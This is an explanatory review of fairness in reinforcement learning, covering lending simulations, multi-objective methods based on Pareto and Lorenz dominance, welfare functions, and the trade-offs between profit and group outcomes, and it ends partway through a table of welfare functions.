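# Fairness in reinforcement learning: multi-objective, welfare-based, action-parity and group-calibration approaches compared

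## Why fairness changes when decisions affect the future

Fairness in reinforcement learning is the study of how a program that makes a series of decisions can treat the people, groups or goals it affects fairly over time. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which such a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to product recommendations, network scheduling, traffic lights and choosing whom to interview for a job. Most work on fairness in machine learning concerns a simpler case, in which a model judges a fixed set of people once. A fairness rule made for that case can fail, or even backfire, when decisions affect who applies later and what condition they are in.

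### A bank as a learning agent

In a simple example, a bank lends repeatedly to the same population. The *state* is the bank's situation at a given moment, such as the current applicants' credit scores. The *action* is to lend or to refuse. The *reward* is the bank's profit on that decision. The bank earns interest if the borrower repays and takes a loss if the borrower defaults. The *policy* is the bank's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance, as in "lend to everyone above 650 and to a random half of those between 600 and 650". Each action can change the state, since a borrower who repays comes back with a higher score. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, the model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP).

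The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the total reward it collects over time. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ per step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with 0 ≤ γ < 1

With γ = 0.9, a profit of 100 two steps from now counts as 81. The *Q-value* Q\*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state s′ comes next:

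Q\*(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′,a′)], with the maximum taken over the next action a′

Planning ahead can change who gets credit. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 4. Lending to an applicant who repays with probability 0.75 then has an expected immediate profit of 0.75 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25. Suppose also that repaying once raises the applicant's chance of repaying the next loan to 0.95, which makes the second loan worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 to the bank, and that a defaulter never gets another loan. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q\*(lend) over two steps is −0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.26, while Q\*(refuse) is 0. A bank that looks two steps ahead therefore lends to an applicant whom a bank looking one step ahead would refuse, even though neither bank has a fairness constraint.

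If actions never change the state, the problem is a *bandit*, which has only one state. For example, a lender might make one loan per round, choosing among several pools of applicants whose repayment rates stay fixed. Much of the theory of fair sequential decisions began with bandits, because the agent has to learn which option is good but doesn't have to plan.

Learning also raises a fairness problem. The bank sees repayment only from people it lends to, so if it refuses a group, it gets no evidence that could correct the refusal. An agent therefore has to *explore*, trying options that look second-best in order to learn about them. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes a test by Li and colleagues on 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. An exploring bandit algorithm more than doubled the Black and Hispanic share of applicants selected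 for interview and raised the quality of those selected. Conventional supervised learning improved hiring rates but picked far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The usual measure of how well an agent learns is *regret*, its total shortfall over all rounds compared with the best policy under a chosen standard. Gajane and colleagues point out that if the standard ignores fairness, an agent can have the lowest possible regret and still be unacceptably unfair.

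### Two criteria for a single decision

Two one-shot criteria recur throughout the field. Let p_j(x) be the share of group j with credit score x, let τ_j(x) be the probability that the bank lends to a member of group j with that score, and let ρ(x) be the probability that someone with that score repays. *Demographic parity* requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate:

Σₓ p_A(x) τ_A(x) = Σₓ p_B(x) τ_B(x)

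*Equal opportunity* requires the same rate only among people who would repay. That rate is the true positive rate, or TPR:

TPR_A = TPR_B, where TPR_j = Σₓ p_j(x) ρ(x) τ_j(x) / Σₓ p_j(x) ρ(x)

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 40 in group A and 80 in group B would repay. Giving 50 loans to each group satisfies demographic parity, regardless of who receives them. Under equal opportunity, if the bank lends to 60 of the 80 applicants in B who would repay, it must lend to 30 of the 40 in A. Equal opportunity does not restrict loans to applicants who would default.

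Both formulas treat p_A and p_B as fixed, but in an MDP these distributions are part of the state, and the bank's policy changes them. The formulas also don't specify a time period, and satisfying them at every step is a different requirement from satisfying them on average over ten years. Finally, they count loans, which are good for a borrower only if the borrower can repay.

### What one round of lending does to credit scores

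Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out what happens to a group's scores after one round of lending. Their bank always maximises profit, either freely or subject to one of the two criteria. They write Δ(x) for the expected change in score of a person who gets a loan at score x, and add this up over the group:

Δμ_j = Σₓ p_j(x) τ_j(x) Δ(x)

A policy does "active harm" to a group if it lowers the group's average score (Δμ_j < 0). It does "relative harm" if the group gains less than it would have under the unconstrained bank's policy.

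The change in a group's average credit score, Δμ_j, first rises and then falls as a larger share of the group receives loans. The first loans go to the safest borrowers, most of whom repay and raise their scores. Each further loan goes to someone riskier and adds less, until more lending lowers the average. Past a certain lending rate, the group is worse off than if nobody in it had borrowed.

A fairness criterion moves the disadvantaged group along this curve. Demographic parity helps the group if the bank was too cautious, but harms it if parity pushes lending past the peak. When the disadvantaged group is small, nearly all the bank's profit comes from the majority, so the bank picks a common lending rate that suits the majority but is too high for the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues proved that equal opportunity can overshoot in the same way. It can also undershoot. If the unconstrained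 bank lends to a smaller share of group A than of group B but already reaches a larger share of A's good borrowers, equal opportunity makes it lend *less* to A. Neither criterion is better for the disadvantaged group in every population.

The unconstrained bank never does active harm in this model. This result assumes that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. That is reasonable for ordinary credit, where the bank loses the principal if the borrower defaults and earns only the interest if the borrower repays. It would not hold for a predatory lender that profits from loans its borrowers cannot afford.

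The researchers ran a test using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, with separate distributions for black and white non-Hispanic people, whose population shares were 18% and 82%. They estimated repayment from whether each person fell at least 90 days behind on an account in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. Under these assumptions, a loan raises the borrower's expected score whenever the chance of repayment exceeds two-thirds. The bank needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even if a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, and about 91% if a default costs ten times as much.

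In the four-to-one case, demographic parity led the bank to lend so widely that the average score of the black group fell. Equal opportunity gave that group roughly the same expected change as plain profit maximisation. In the ten-to-one case, none of the policies caused active harm. The harm from demographic parity occurred in a real distribution of scores, but the score changes were invented, and a milder penalty for default would have let the bank lend more widely before the average fell. A theorem shows that equal opportunity can also cause active harm in some populations, but it did not do so in this data set.

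One limit of the model is that a refused applicant's score stays the same on average, so wrongful refusals appear only as a widening gap between groups. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends that group too little to begin with, and the criteria help in a wider range of cases. Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping the criteria and maximising Δμ_A directly, subject to a cap on the bank's lost profit. This is close to a reinforcement-learning objective, but its usefulness is limited by the accuracy of the model of Δ(x).

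### From one round to many

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues extended the lending problem in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020) by simulating it over many rounds. Srinivasan's account of the study's software, *ML-fairness-gym* (2020), describes two groups that start with different score distributions and a bank that learns score thresholds from the loans it has made. Applicants can apply again, and their score and their group's average rise when they repay and fall when they default. One simulated bank maximised profit, and another maximised profit subject to equal opportunity at each step.

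In the simulation, charted over 100 steps, the equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximising bank would have. That group's credit scores then fell more than the other group's, and the gap between them was wider by the end than under profit maximisation. The disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans. Whether it was better or worse off depends on whether one judges by credit scores or by access to credit, and the simulation provides no basis for choosing between them.

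The other finding is that equal true positive rates at every step did not produce equal true positive rates over the whole run. Suppose group A has 100 good borrowers in year one and 20 in year two, while group B has 20 and then 100. The bank reaches 80% of good borrowers in both groups in the first year and 40% in the second. The rates are equal within each year, but over both years the bank has reached 88 of 120 good borrowers in group A (73%) and 56 of 120 in group B (47%). This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, which can arise when the groups change size or quality while the policy also changes.

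Later work has mostly added ways for people to respond to decisions. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a lending simulator in which approvals encourage members of a group to apply again and richer groups apply more. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting characteristics come from a standard income data set in which the men are wealthier. A bank that learned to narrow the gap in true positive rates soon reduced the difference in approval rates to 0.01, after which the constraint had no further effect. The men went on to file four times as many applications as the women and received four times as many loans per person. The final wealth gap was 1,087, compared with 1,181 for a bank that ignored fairness. Penalising the bank for the wealth gap itself reduced the gap to 46.5, with a profit of 4.91 million, compared with 7.50 million for the bank that pursued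 profit alone.

The mechanism differs from the one in 2018. Borrowers in this simulator lose nothing when they default, so lending too much cannot hurt them, and the damage comes entirely from who keeps applying. Focusing on wealth was also not enough by itself. When the bank maximised the poorer group's wealth instead of penalising the wealth gap, the final gap was 3,082 because the women's wealth grew about ten times as fast as the men's.

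People can also leave the applicant pool, which a fairness criterion applied only to current applicants cannot detect. In the simulations of *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, applicants may opt out after repeated unjust denials. Without any fairness constraint, measured fairness improved because disadvantaged applicants had left. Palit and colleagues saw a similar decline under equal opportunity. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at around 5 to 7%, then fell to as little as 1.8%, while the men's share rose to between 9 and 12%.

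Aiming for long-run fairness also has problems. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) reports lending policies under which two groups' loan and repayment probabilities differ widely for about 20 steps before settling close together. Parity may also not last. In the model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), chance alone drives equal groups apart temporarily, and a very small advantage for one group can keep them apart permanently through network effects. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) trains classifiers under explicit limits on delayed harm and allows for applications that need fairness both immediately and later.

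All these results depend on the modeller's assumptions about how people behave. *Equal Improvability* (2022) gives an example in which three existing criteria harm long-term fairness, and obtains it by changing the formula for how much rejected applicants improve. *FairSense* (2025), another simulation tool, describes its output as "what-if" analysis whose validity depends on how accurately the environment is modelled. The simulations show that a one-shot criterion can go wrong over time, and how, but not how often this happens in actual lending. Measuring that would require data that banks rarely have, since a record of past loans reflects only the policy in force at the time.

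### Whom to treat fairly, in what, and when

Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness for agents of this kind. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, call these definitions "highly inconsistent" and note that some exclude one another. They attribute this partly to work on single applications, such as household devices or network traffic, and partly to borrowing from other fields, such as welfare economics. No structured method exists for choosing a definition to suit a problem, which they say leads to "often arbitrary choices of fairness definitions, without sufficient justification".

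The inconsistency also appears in the survey by Gajane and colleagues, which has a table sorting 17 theoretical results under six notions of fairness. Even rules listed under the same notion can conflict. Under "individual fairness", the table includes one rule that an agent may not favour an option with a lower expected reward, and another that the agent must select each option as often as that option would turn out best. If one applicant pool has the higher expected reward and would turn out best 60% of the time, the first rule lets the bank lend to that pool every time, while the second requires it to lend to the other pool in 40% of rounds.

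Much of the disagreement comes from three choices that authors often make without discussing them. One is who or what the agent must treat fairly: the available actions, individual users, separate objectives such as profit and safety, or demographic groups. A rule that protects actions protects people only when each action represents a person or a group, as in "lend to this applicant" but not "raise the interest rate".

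A fairness rule must also specify which quantity to compare, because the decision-maker's reward and the affected person's benefit can conflict. Suppose a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Lending to the applicant from the earlier example, who has a 75% chance of repaying, loses the bank 0.25 units on average. Under the score changes that Liu and colleagues assumed, the same loan raises the applicant's expected credit score by about 19 points. Refusing the loan is therefore acceptable under a fairness rule based on the bank's immediate profit but counts as a loss under one based on the borrower's score.

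Fairness also depends on the period over which it is measured. A lender that funds two businesses on alternate days treats them unequally each day but equally over every two days. If the lender instead tosses a coin each year and funds only the winner for that year, the businesses have the same expected funding but never receive equal funding within a year. Whether these lenders count as fair depends on whether the definition applies at every step, within each episode (one complete run of the process), or on average in the long run.

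Multi-objective methods give each objective, user or group its own component of the reward and look for policies where no component can be improved without worsening another. Welfare-based methods combine everyone's long-term returns into one score and maximise it, usually with a score that rises more when someone badly off gains. Action parity forbids the agent from giving an action a higher probability than another action with a higher Q-value. Under calibrated selection, the agent chooses each option with probability equal to its chance of having the best realised outcome. A related property, calibration within groups, requires predictions to match average outcomes separately within each group. Group parity requires a chosen statistic, such as long-term return, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. Demographic parity and equal opportunity are forms of it for one-shot decisions.

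## Keeping several objectives apart: vector rewards and Pareto-optimal policies

An ordinary MDP gives the agent one number as the reward for each action. A *multi-objective MDP* has the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but its reward is a vector, a list with one number for each objective, user or group. The agent totals each component separately, so the expected return of a policy π is also a vector:

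V^π = (V₁, …, V_d), where V_i is the expected discounted sum of component i

Unlike two different numbers, two vectors can't always be ranked. Suppose a city uses an agent to plan a bus line, and the vector gives the daily trips, in thousands, that the line serves in the north and in the south. A line that serves (4, 4) is better than one that serves (3, 3), but neither (4, 4) nor (10, 0) is better until someone decides how much a trip in the north is worth compared with one in the south.

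A vector v *Pareto-dominates* v′ if v_i ≥ v′_i in every component and v_i > v′_i in at least one, which leaves some pairs of vectors unranked. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy's return dominates its own, and the returns of all such policies form the *Pareto front*. If the city can choose among lines with returns (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) and (3, 3), only (3, 3) drops out, because (4, 4) dominates it. Two of the remaining lines leave a whole district without service, so Pareto optimality does not limit how unequal a policy can be.

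### Two meanings of the reward vector

In some work, each component of the reward vector is the benefit to one user or group, as with the two districts. In other work, the components are performance and fairness, so one component measures equality.

The choice of reward components changes which policies count as Pareto-optimal. Suppose one bus line gives two districts (5, 8) trips and another gives them (4, 4). With one component per district, the first line dominates because both districts get more trips. If the components are instead the total number of trips and the negative of the gap between the districts, the lines score (13, −3) and (8, 0), and neither dominates. The second line is now Pareto-optimal only because it is equal, even though it is worse for both districts, which philosophers call levelling down.

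*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) simulates two agents playing the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a sum and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Each agent learns one set of Q-values for its own payoff and another for a fairness reward, which it earns whenever the two agents' payoffs are equal. It then acts on a weighted sum of the two Q-values.

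As the weight on fairness rose, proposers went from offering an equal split about 85% of the time to almost always. Responders mostly demanded half at low weights, were more often willing to accept a low offer at moderate weights, and went back to demanding half at higher weights. When the reward depended almost entirely on fairness, responders used every threshold about equally often, including one too high to accept an equal split, because leaving both players with zero also earned the fairness reward. Zhang and colleagues wanted to model human behaviour, but a designer who adds an equality score to an agent's reward could see the same effects.

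Treating fairness as a component also lets a designer include several definitions of it at once. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework by Cimpean and colleagues (2023) that turns six notions of fairness into objectives and searches for Pareto-optimal trade-offs among them. This is useful because definitions of fairness conflict, and the designer can see how much of one notion a policy gives up to satisfy another.

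### Weighted sums and sets of policies

*Single-policy* methods fix the preferences before training and learn one policy. The simplest reduces the vector to one number, a weighted sum, which any standard algorithm can maximise. For the two districts, this sum is wV₁ + (1 − w)V₂.

Adjusting the weight w does not gradually shift the balance between north and south. The lines (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever the value of w, either 10w or 10(1 − w) is at least 5, so the weighted sum never selects (4, 4), even though that line is Pareto-optimal. At w = 0.51 the agent puts the whole line in the north, and at w = 0.49 it puts the whole line in the south. Geometrically, a weighted sum can never select (4, 4) because it sits in a dent in the front, below the straight segment joining (10, 0) to (0, 10).

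A randomised policy can dominate (4, 4) in expectation. If the city tosses a fair coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the expected return is (5, 5). The weighted sum still cannot single out this policy. At w = 0.5, the fair coin, every biased coin and each line on its own get the same score, and at any other weight either (10, 0) or (0, 10) scores highest. If the city builds only one line, the coin toss still leaves one district with nothing.

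*Multi-policy* methods learn a whole set of policies, and stakeholders choose one after seeing what each delivers. Some keep only the policies that are best under at least one weighted sum, a set called the *convex coverage set*. This set is relatively small, but it omits (4, 4) if the agent cannot randomise. Other methods aim to find the entire Pareto front.

The front can double in size with every decision, as in an example that Michailidis and colleagues repeat from Perny and colleagues (2013). This happens, for instance, when an agent hands out prizes worth 1, 2, 4 and so on, giving each prize to one of two users. With three prizes, the first user can end up with any whole number from 0 to 7, and the second user gets the rest. All eight outcomes are Pareto-optimal because one user can gain only at the other's expense. With 20 prizes, there are 1,048,576 such outcomes.

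### Lorenz dominance

Most of those million outcomes are very unequal. *Lorenz dominance*, which comes from the economics of income inequality, discards many such outcomes without setting a weight for each user. It makes sense only when the components are benefits to users or groups on a common scale, because it begins by sorting them from lowest to highest. It then takes running totals:

L(v) = (v₍₁₎, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎, …, v₍₁₎ + … + v₍d₎)

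The first entry of the Lorenz vector L(v) is the return of the worst-off user, the second is the combined return of the two worst-off users, and the last is the total return of all users. A vector v Lorenz-dominates v′ if L(v) Pareto-dominates L(v′).

Neither (8, 0) nor (5, 3) Pareto-dominates the other. Their running totals are (0, 8) and (3, 8), so (5, 3) Lorenz-dominates (8, 0) because it gives the worst-off user more and has the same total. Moving 3 units from the better-off user to the worse-off one turns (8, 0) into (5, 3). Under the Pigou–Dalton principle in economics, any such transfer is an improvement if it doesn't reverse who is ahead. In the example with three prizes, Lorenz dominance cuts the eight outcomes to two, (3, 4) and (4, 3).

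A Lorenz-optimal set can still contain very unequal policies. The return vectors (8, 0) and (3, 4) have running totals (0, 8) and (3, 7), so neither dominates the other and both stay in the set. Michailidis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The last running total is the sum of all returns, so if one policy has the highest sum, no other policy can Lorenz-dominate it, however unequal it is. Lorenz-optimal sets can also grow exponentially in theory, although they are usually much smaller than Pareto fronts.

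To let decision-makers adjust the strictness of the test, Michailidis and colleagues mix the sorted vector σ(v) with its running totals and compare vectors on the result:

λσ(v) + (1 − λ)L(v), with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1

At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance. As λ rises, fewer policies drop out, and the surviving set always contains the Lorenz front and lies inside the Pareto front. For example, the mixture turns (8, 0) into (0, 8) and (5, 4) into (4, 9 − 4λ), so (5, 4) eliminates (8, 0) only if λ is at most 0.25. Even at λ = 1 the test can eliminate policies that Pareto dominance keeps, because it compares sorted returns, regardless of which user gets which. For instance, (4, 2) eliminates (1, 3), since the sorted vectors are (2, 4) and (1, 3).

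### How a Lorenz Conditioned Network learns

A Lorenz Conditioned Network (LCN) is a single neural network that stores many policies. Its inputs are the current state, the number of steps left and a target return for each group, and its output is a probability for each action. A user who wants a different trade-off between groups enters different target returns.

1. The program fills a memory with episodes of random actions. For each step it records the state, the action, the steps left and the return that the rest of the episode actually produced.
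2. It finds the returns in memory that no other return Lorenz-dominates. It picks one at random and raises it by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of those returns. This gives a target slightly beyond what the agent has achieved.
3. It feeds the target to the network and runs new episodes with the actions that come out.
4. It stores what those episodes really achieved and throws out the least useful records. These are the ones whose returns lie farthest from the nearest undominated return, with a penalty for near-duplicates.
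5. It trains the network to predict the recorded action from the state, the steps left and the return that followed. It then goes back to step 2.

Step 5 works even when an episode misses its target. If the target was (6, 4) and the episode produced (5, 3), its actions are still a correct example of how to get (5, 3). The method adapts the earlier Pareto Conditioned Network (PCN), which uses Pareto dominance in steps 2 and 4.

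Because very unequal returns such as (8, 0) can survive the Lorenz test, two variants measure each record's distance from a different point in step 4. LCN-Redist takes the return with the highest total and divides that total equally, so that (8, 0) becomes (4, 4), and uses the result as the point. LCN-Mean uses the average of all undominated returns.

### A transport line for Xi'an

Michailidis and colleagues tested the method on designing a transport line in Xi'an, China. They divided the city into 841 cells of one square kilometre and estimated travel demand from a month of location data from 25 million mobile phones. The agent moves between neighbouring cells for 20 steps, and its path becomes the line. They sorted the cells by average house price into 2 to 10 equal-sized groups. Each component of the reward is the share of one group's travel demand that the latest extension satisfies.

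They scored the learned sets of policies mainly by hypervolume and Sen welfare. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set covers, so it is high for a varied set of efficient policies. Sen welfare is the total return multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all groups receive the same. The table gives normalised averages over five runs.

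| Groups | Hypervolume, PCN | Hypervolume, LCN | Sen welfare, PCN | Sen welfare, LCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

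With two to four groups, the Pareto method covered more of the space than LCN, and its lead was large at four. With five or more groups, LCN covered more. The exact crossover is not very stable. *Lorenz Conditioned Networks for Fair Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, reports an earlier version of the experiment in which LCN pulled ahead only at six groups.

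Every Lorenz-optimal policy is also Pareto-optimal, so a perfectly learned Pareto front would have at least as much hypervolume as a perfectly learned Lorenz front. LCN's lead in hypervolume therefore comes from how well each method learned its front. Both had only 30,000 training steps, and with ten groups PCN had far too many trade-offs to learn in that time. It finished with more than 60 policies whose combined hypervolume rounded to zero, while LCN had fewer than ten policies and scored 0.46.

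LCN had the higher Sen welfare throughout, which is less surprising because Sen welfare rewards the equality that LCN is designed to find. LCN also led on this measure in a second test in Amsterdam, although with four groups its lead was only 0.45 to 0.42. In Xi'an, raising λ from 0 towards 1 increased hypervolume and lowered Sen welfare, as expected from the theory.

### Fair sets built from a welfare function

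*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) builds a set of fair policies another way, by training a network that takes a list of weights as an extra input. Training uses many randomly drawn lists. The weights belong to a generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts the returns and puts most weight on the worst-off. Whoever uses the network can therefore choose how much priority to give the worst-off user, whoever that is.

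Their agent also keeps track of what each user has already received. Suppose two users have received (10, 0) so far in an episode, and the last action can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With a weight of 0.8 on the smaller amount and 0.2 on the larger, (0, 10) scores 2 and (5, 5) scores 5, so an agent that considers only future rewards chooses (5, 5). Over the whole episode, however, the totals would be (10, 10) or (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so an agent that also counts past rewards chooses (0, 10).

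Siddique and colleagues also prove that the convex coverage set always contains a policy with the highest possible welfare score, but this holds only if the agent may randomise. With the same weights, the fixed bus lines (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) score 2, 2 and 4, and the convex coverage set omits (4, 4), the best of the three. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has an expected return of (5, 5), which scores 5 and belongs to the set.

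They tested their methods on three simulated problems: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resource, and choosing advertisements for seven products. In all three, the new methods had the highest welfare scores, which they were trained to maximise. The version with both memory and randomisation also had the highest hypervolume. Its margin over the best existing method was clear for resource gathering (24.4 against 17.5) and small for the two species (2.91 against 2.82). For advertising, the margin (10.62 against 10.55) was far smaller than the variation between runs.

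### When the decision-maker has its own interest

The bus planner's only stake in the outcome is the passengers' benefit, but a lender's profit can conflict with its borrowers' credit scores, as in the earlier loan example. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, criticise earlier methods that measure fairness to a group by the decision-maker's own reward. In criminal sentencing, these methods would judge fairness to defendants by how well the sentences serve the judge's aims.

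They give the agent a reward with three parts:

R = λ_D R_D + λ_Q R_Q + λ_F R_F

R_D is the lender's profit. R_Q is the sum of the two groups' credit scores after the decision. R_F is higher when the decision narrows the gap between the groups' accumulated scores. Although the three rewards are combined in a weighted sum, the sum can select balanced outcomes because one of them depends on the gap. For group outcomes of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the total minus the gap is 0, 0 and 8.

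A gap term on its own invites levelling down, so Blandin and Kash add a *no-harm* condition. A policy harms a group if the group's expected total credit score is lower than it would be with a lender that maximises profit alone. This resembles the "relative harm" of Liu and colleagues, extended to a whole sequence of loans. Their main theorem says that if λ_Q = λ_F, the policy never harms the disadvantaged group, meaning the one with the lower score under the profit-only lender. The reason is a piece of arithmetic. If the groups' totals are Y₀ and Y₁, then

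Y₀ + Y₁ − |Y₁ − Y₀| = 2 min(Y₀, Y₁)

With equal weights, the agent therefore maximises profit plus a multiple of the lower group's score. No policy earns more than the profit-only lender's, so the agent can't gain by switching from it to one that worsens that score.

Other weights give less protection. If λ_Q is larger than λ_F, at least one group is not harmed, but the agent may harm the disadvantaged group for a bigger gain to the other. If λ_F is larger, the agent may harm both groups to make them equal, unless they would already have been equal under the profit-only lender.

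The proof treats the average gap between the groups as the gap between their averages, but the two differ when luck decides which group is ahead. Suppose the profit-only lender produces totals of (10, 0) in half of all episodes and (0, 12) in the other half. The groups average 5 and 6, but the average gap is 11, so the average total minus the average gap is 0. A policy that always produces (1, 1) scores 2 on the same measure. If that policy sacrifices little profit, an agent with equal weights will prefer it, and the disadvantaged group's average will fall from 5 to 1. The guarantee holds if the same group trails in every episode under the profit-only lender.

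Blandin and Kash simulated three lending scenarios, with two loan decisions per episode and three possible credit scores, at which applicants repay with probability 25%, 67% or 75%. In the first scenario, the disadvantaged group's score fell even after it repaid. In the second, a lender that considered only profit left the groups equal. In the third, scores could drift without any loan, in a way that favoured one group. A lender bound by an equal-opportunity constraint lowered both groups' average scores in all three scenarios. In the first, it met the constraint partly by making poor decisions for the advantaged group, which lowered that group's scores. The policy that weighted all three parts of the reward equally raised both groups' scores in every scenario, and it gave up less profit than a policy that maximised only the lower group's score.

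An earlier experiment, from 2022, shows how steep the price can be. In ten-step episodes, Blandin and Kash, in *Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards*, compared four lenders, using a slightly different version of the reward:

| What the lender maximises | Profit | Disadvantaged group's score | Advantaged group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.937 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| Profit, with an equal-opportunity constraint | 0.860 | 0.531 | 0.713 |
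| Profit and credit scores | 0.625 | 0.883 | 0.782 |
| Profit, credit scores and equality | 0.278 | 0.906 | 0.839 |

The constraint again left both groups worse off and widened the gap between them. Adding credit scores to the objective reduced profit by a third and greatly helped the disadvantaged group, whose score overtook the advantaged group's. Adding equality as well cut the remaining profit by more than half, a step few lenders would take voluntarily. It raised the disadvantaged group's score by only 0.023 and the advantaged group's by 0.057, which narrowed the gap from 0.101 to 0.067.

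The method handles only two groups and needs a measurable qualification, such as a credit score. The agent's state must also include the running gap between the groups, which makes learning harder.

### Does a menu postpone the ethical choice?

A critic can object that multi-policy methods leave the ethical choice to an official, who may have no better grounds for making it than the programmer had. Pareto optimality treats (10, 0) and (4, 4) as equally acceptable, so the official still has to decide what the north and the south deserve.

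Defenders reply that the choice exists either way and that a menu of policies makes it explicit. Michailidis and colleagues argue that fixing a reward before training requires exact preferences that decision-makers rarely have, and may exclude policies they would have wanted. A planner who sets w = 0.51 has in effect denied the south a bus line, perhaps without knowing it. If the planner instead picks (10, 0) from a list that also contains (4, 4), they know exactly what the south is losing and can be asked to justify it. The table of four lenders shows a bank or its regulator the same kind of trade-off.

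This reply is convincing when the set of policies is small and complete. It is much weaker for the 60-odd policies that PCN learned for ten groups in Xi'an. People would have to compare ten numbers for each policy, and they could not consider most of the available trade-offs because the training found almost none of them.

Some ethical choices also come before there is a set of policies to choose from. Someone decided to group Xi'an's residents by house price and to measure the share of demand served, and a planner who grouped them by age or disability would get a different set. Using Lorenz dominance means assuming that it doesn't matter which group receives which return. The choice of algorithm also depends on values. Michailidis and colleagues recommend LCN-Redist to decision-makers who want many varied options, and LCN or LCN-Mean to those who put strict fairness first. Someone must then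 choose from the resulting set, because an agent that has learned 60 Pareto-optimal policies can run only one at a time, and Pareto dominance does not rank them.

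## Scoring everyone's returns with one welfare function

A *welfare function* turns everyone's returns into a single score, so it can rank policies that Pareto dominance leaves unranked. If a policy gives n parties the expected returns v = (v₁, …, v_n), its score is W(v), and the agent looks for the policy with the highest score. The designer decides before training how much one party's gain counts against another's loss, instead of choosing from a set of policies afterward.

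### What a fair score must do

*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) sets three requirements for a fair solution. *Efficiency* means that a policy scores higher than any policy it Pareto-dominates. Reuel and Ma point out that without this requirement, giving everyone nothing could be considered as good as giving everyone something. *Impartiality* means that it doesn't matter who receives which return, so (7, 3) and (3, 7) score the same. *Equity* is the Pigou–Dalton principle that a transfer to a worse-off party is an improvement if it doesn't reverse who is ahead, so (6, 4) must score higher than (7, 3).

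The plain sum of returns is efficient and impartial but generally fails equity, as *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, because a transfer between parties leaves the sum unchanged. Scoring outcomes only by the worst-off party's return has other gaps. It gives (4, 4) and (4, 9) the same score, although the second is better for one party and worse for nobody. It also gives (2, 5, 9) and (2, 6, 8) the same score, although a transfer from the best-off party to the middle one has made the second more equal.

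Impartiality also assumes that all parties have equal claims. A designer who wants a hospital's network traffic to count for more than a shop's has to give up impartiality and assign weights to specific parties.

### The main functions and how they are related

In the table, v₍₁₎ is the lowest return, v₍₂₎ the second lowest, and so on. The weights of the generalised Gini function add up to 1 and never increase from the worst-off party to the best-off.

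| Welfare function | Formula | Score of (10, 0) | Score of (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | v₁ + … + v_n | 10 | 8 |
| Maximin | min(v₁, …, v_n) | 0 | 4 |
| Generalised Gini | w₁v₍₁₎ + … + w_n v₍n₎ | 10(1 − w₁) | 4 |
| Nash | (v₁ × … × v_n)^(1/n) | 0 | 4 |
| Power mean, p ≤ 1 and p ≠ 0 | ((v₁^p + … + v_n^p)/n)^(1/p) | 2.5 at p = 0.5 | 4 |
| α-fair, α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1 | (v₁^(1−α) + … + v_n^(1−α))/(1 − α) | 6.3 at α = 0.5 | 8 at α = 0.5 |

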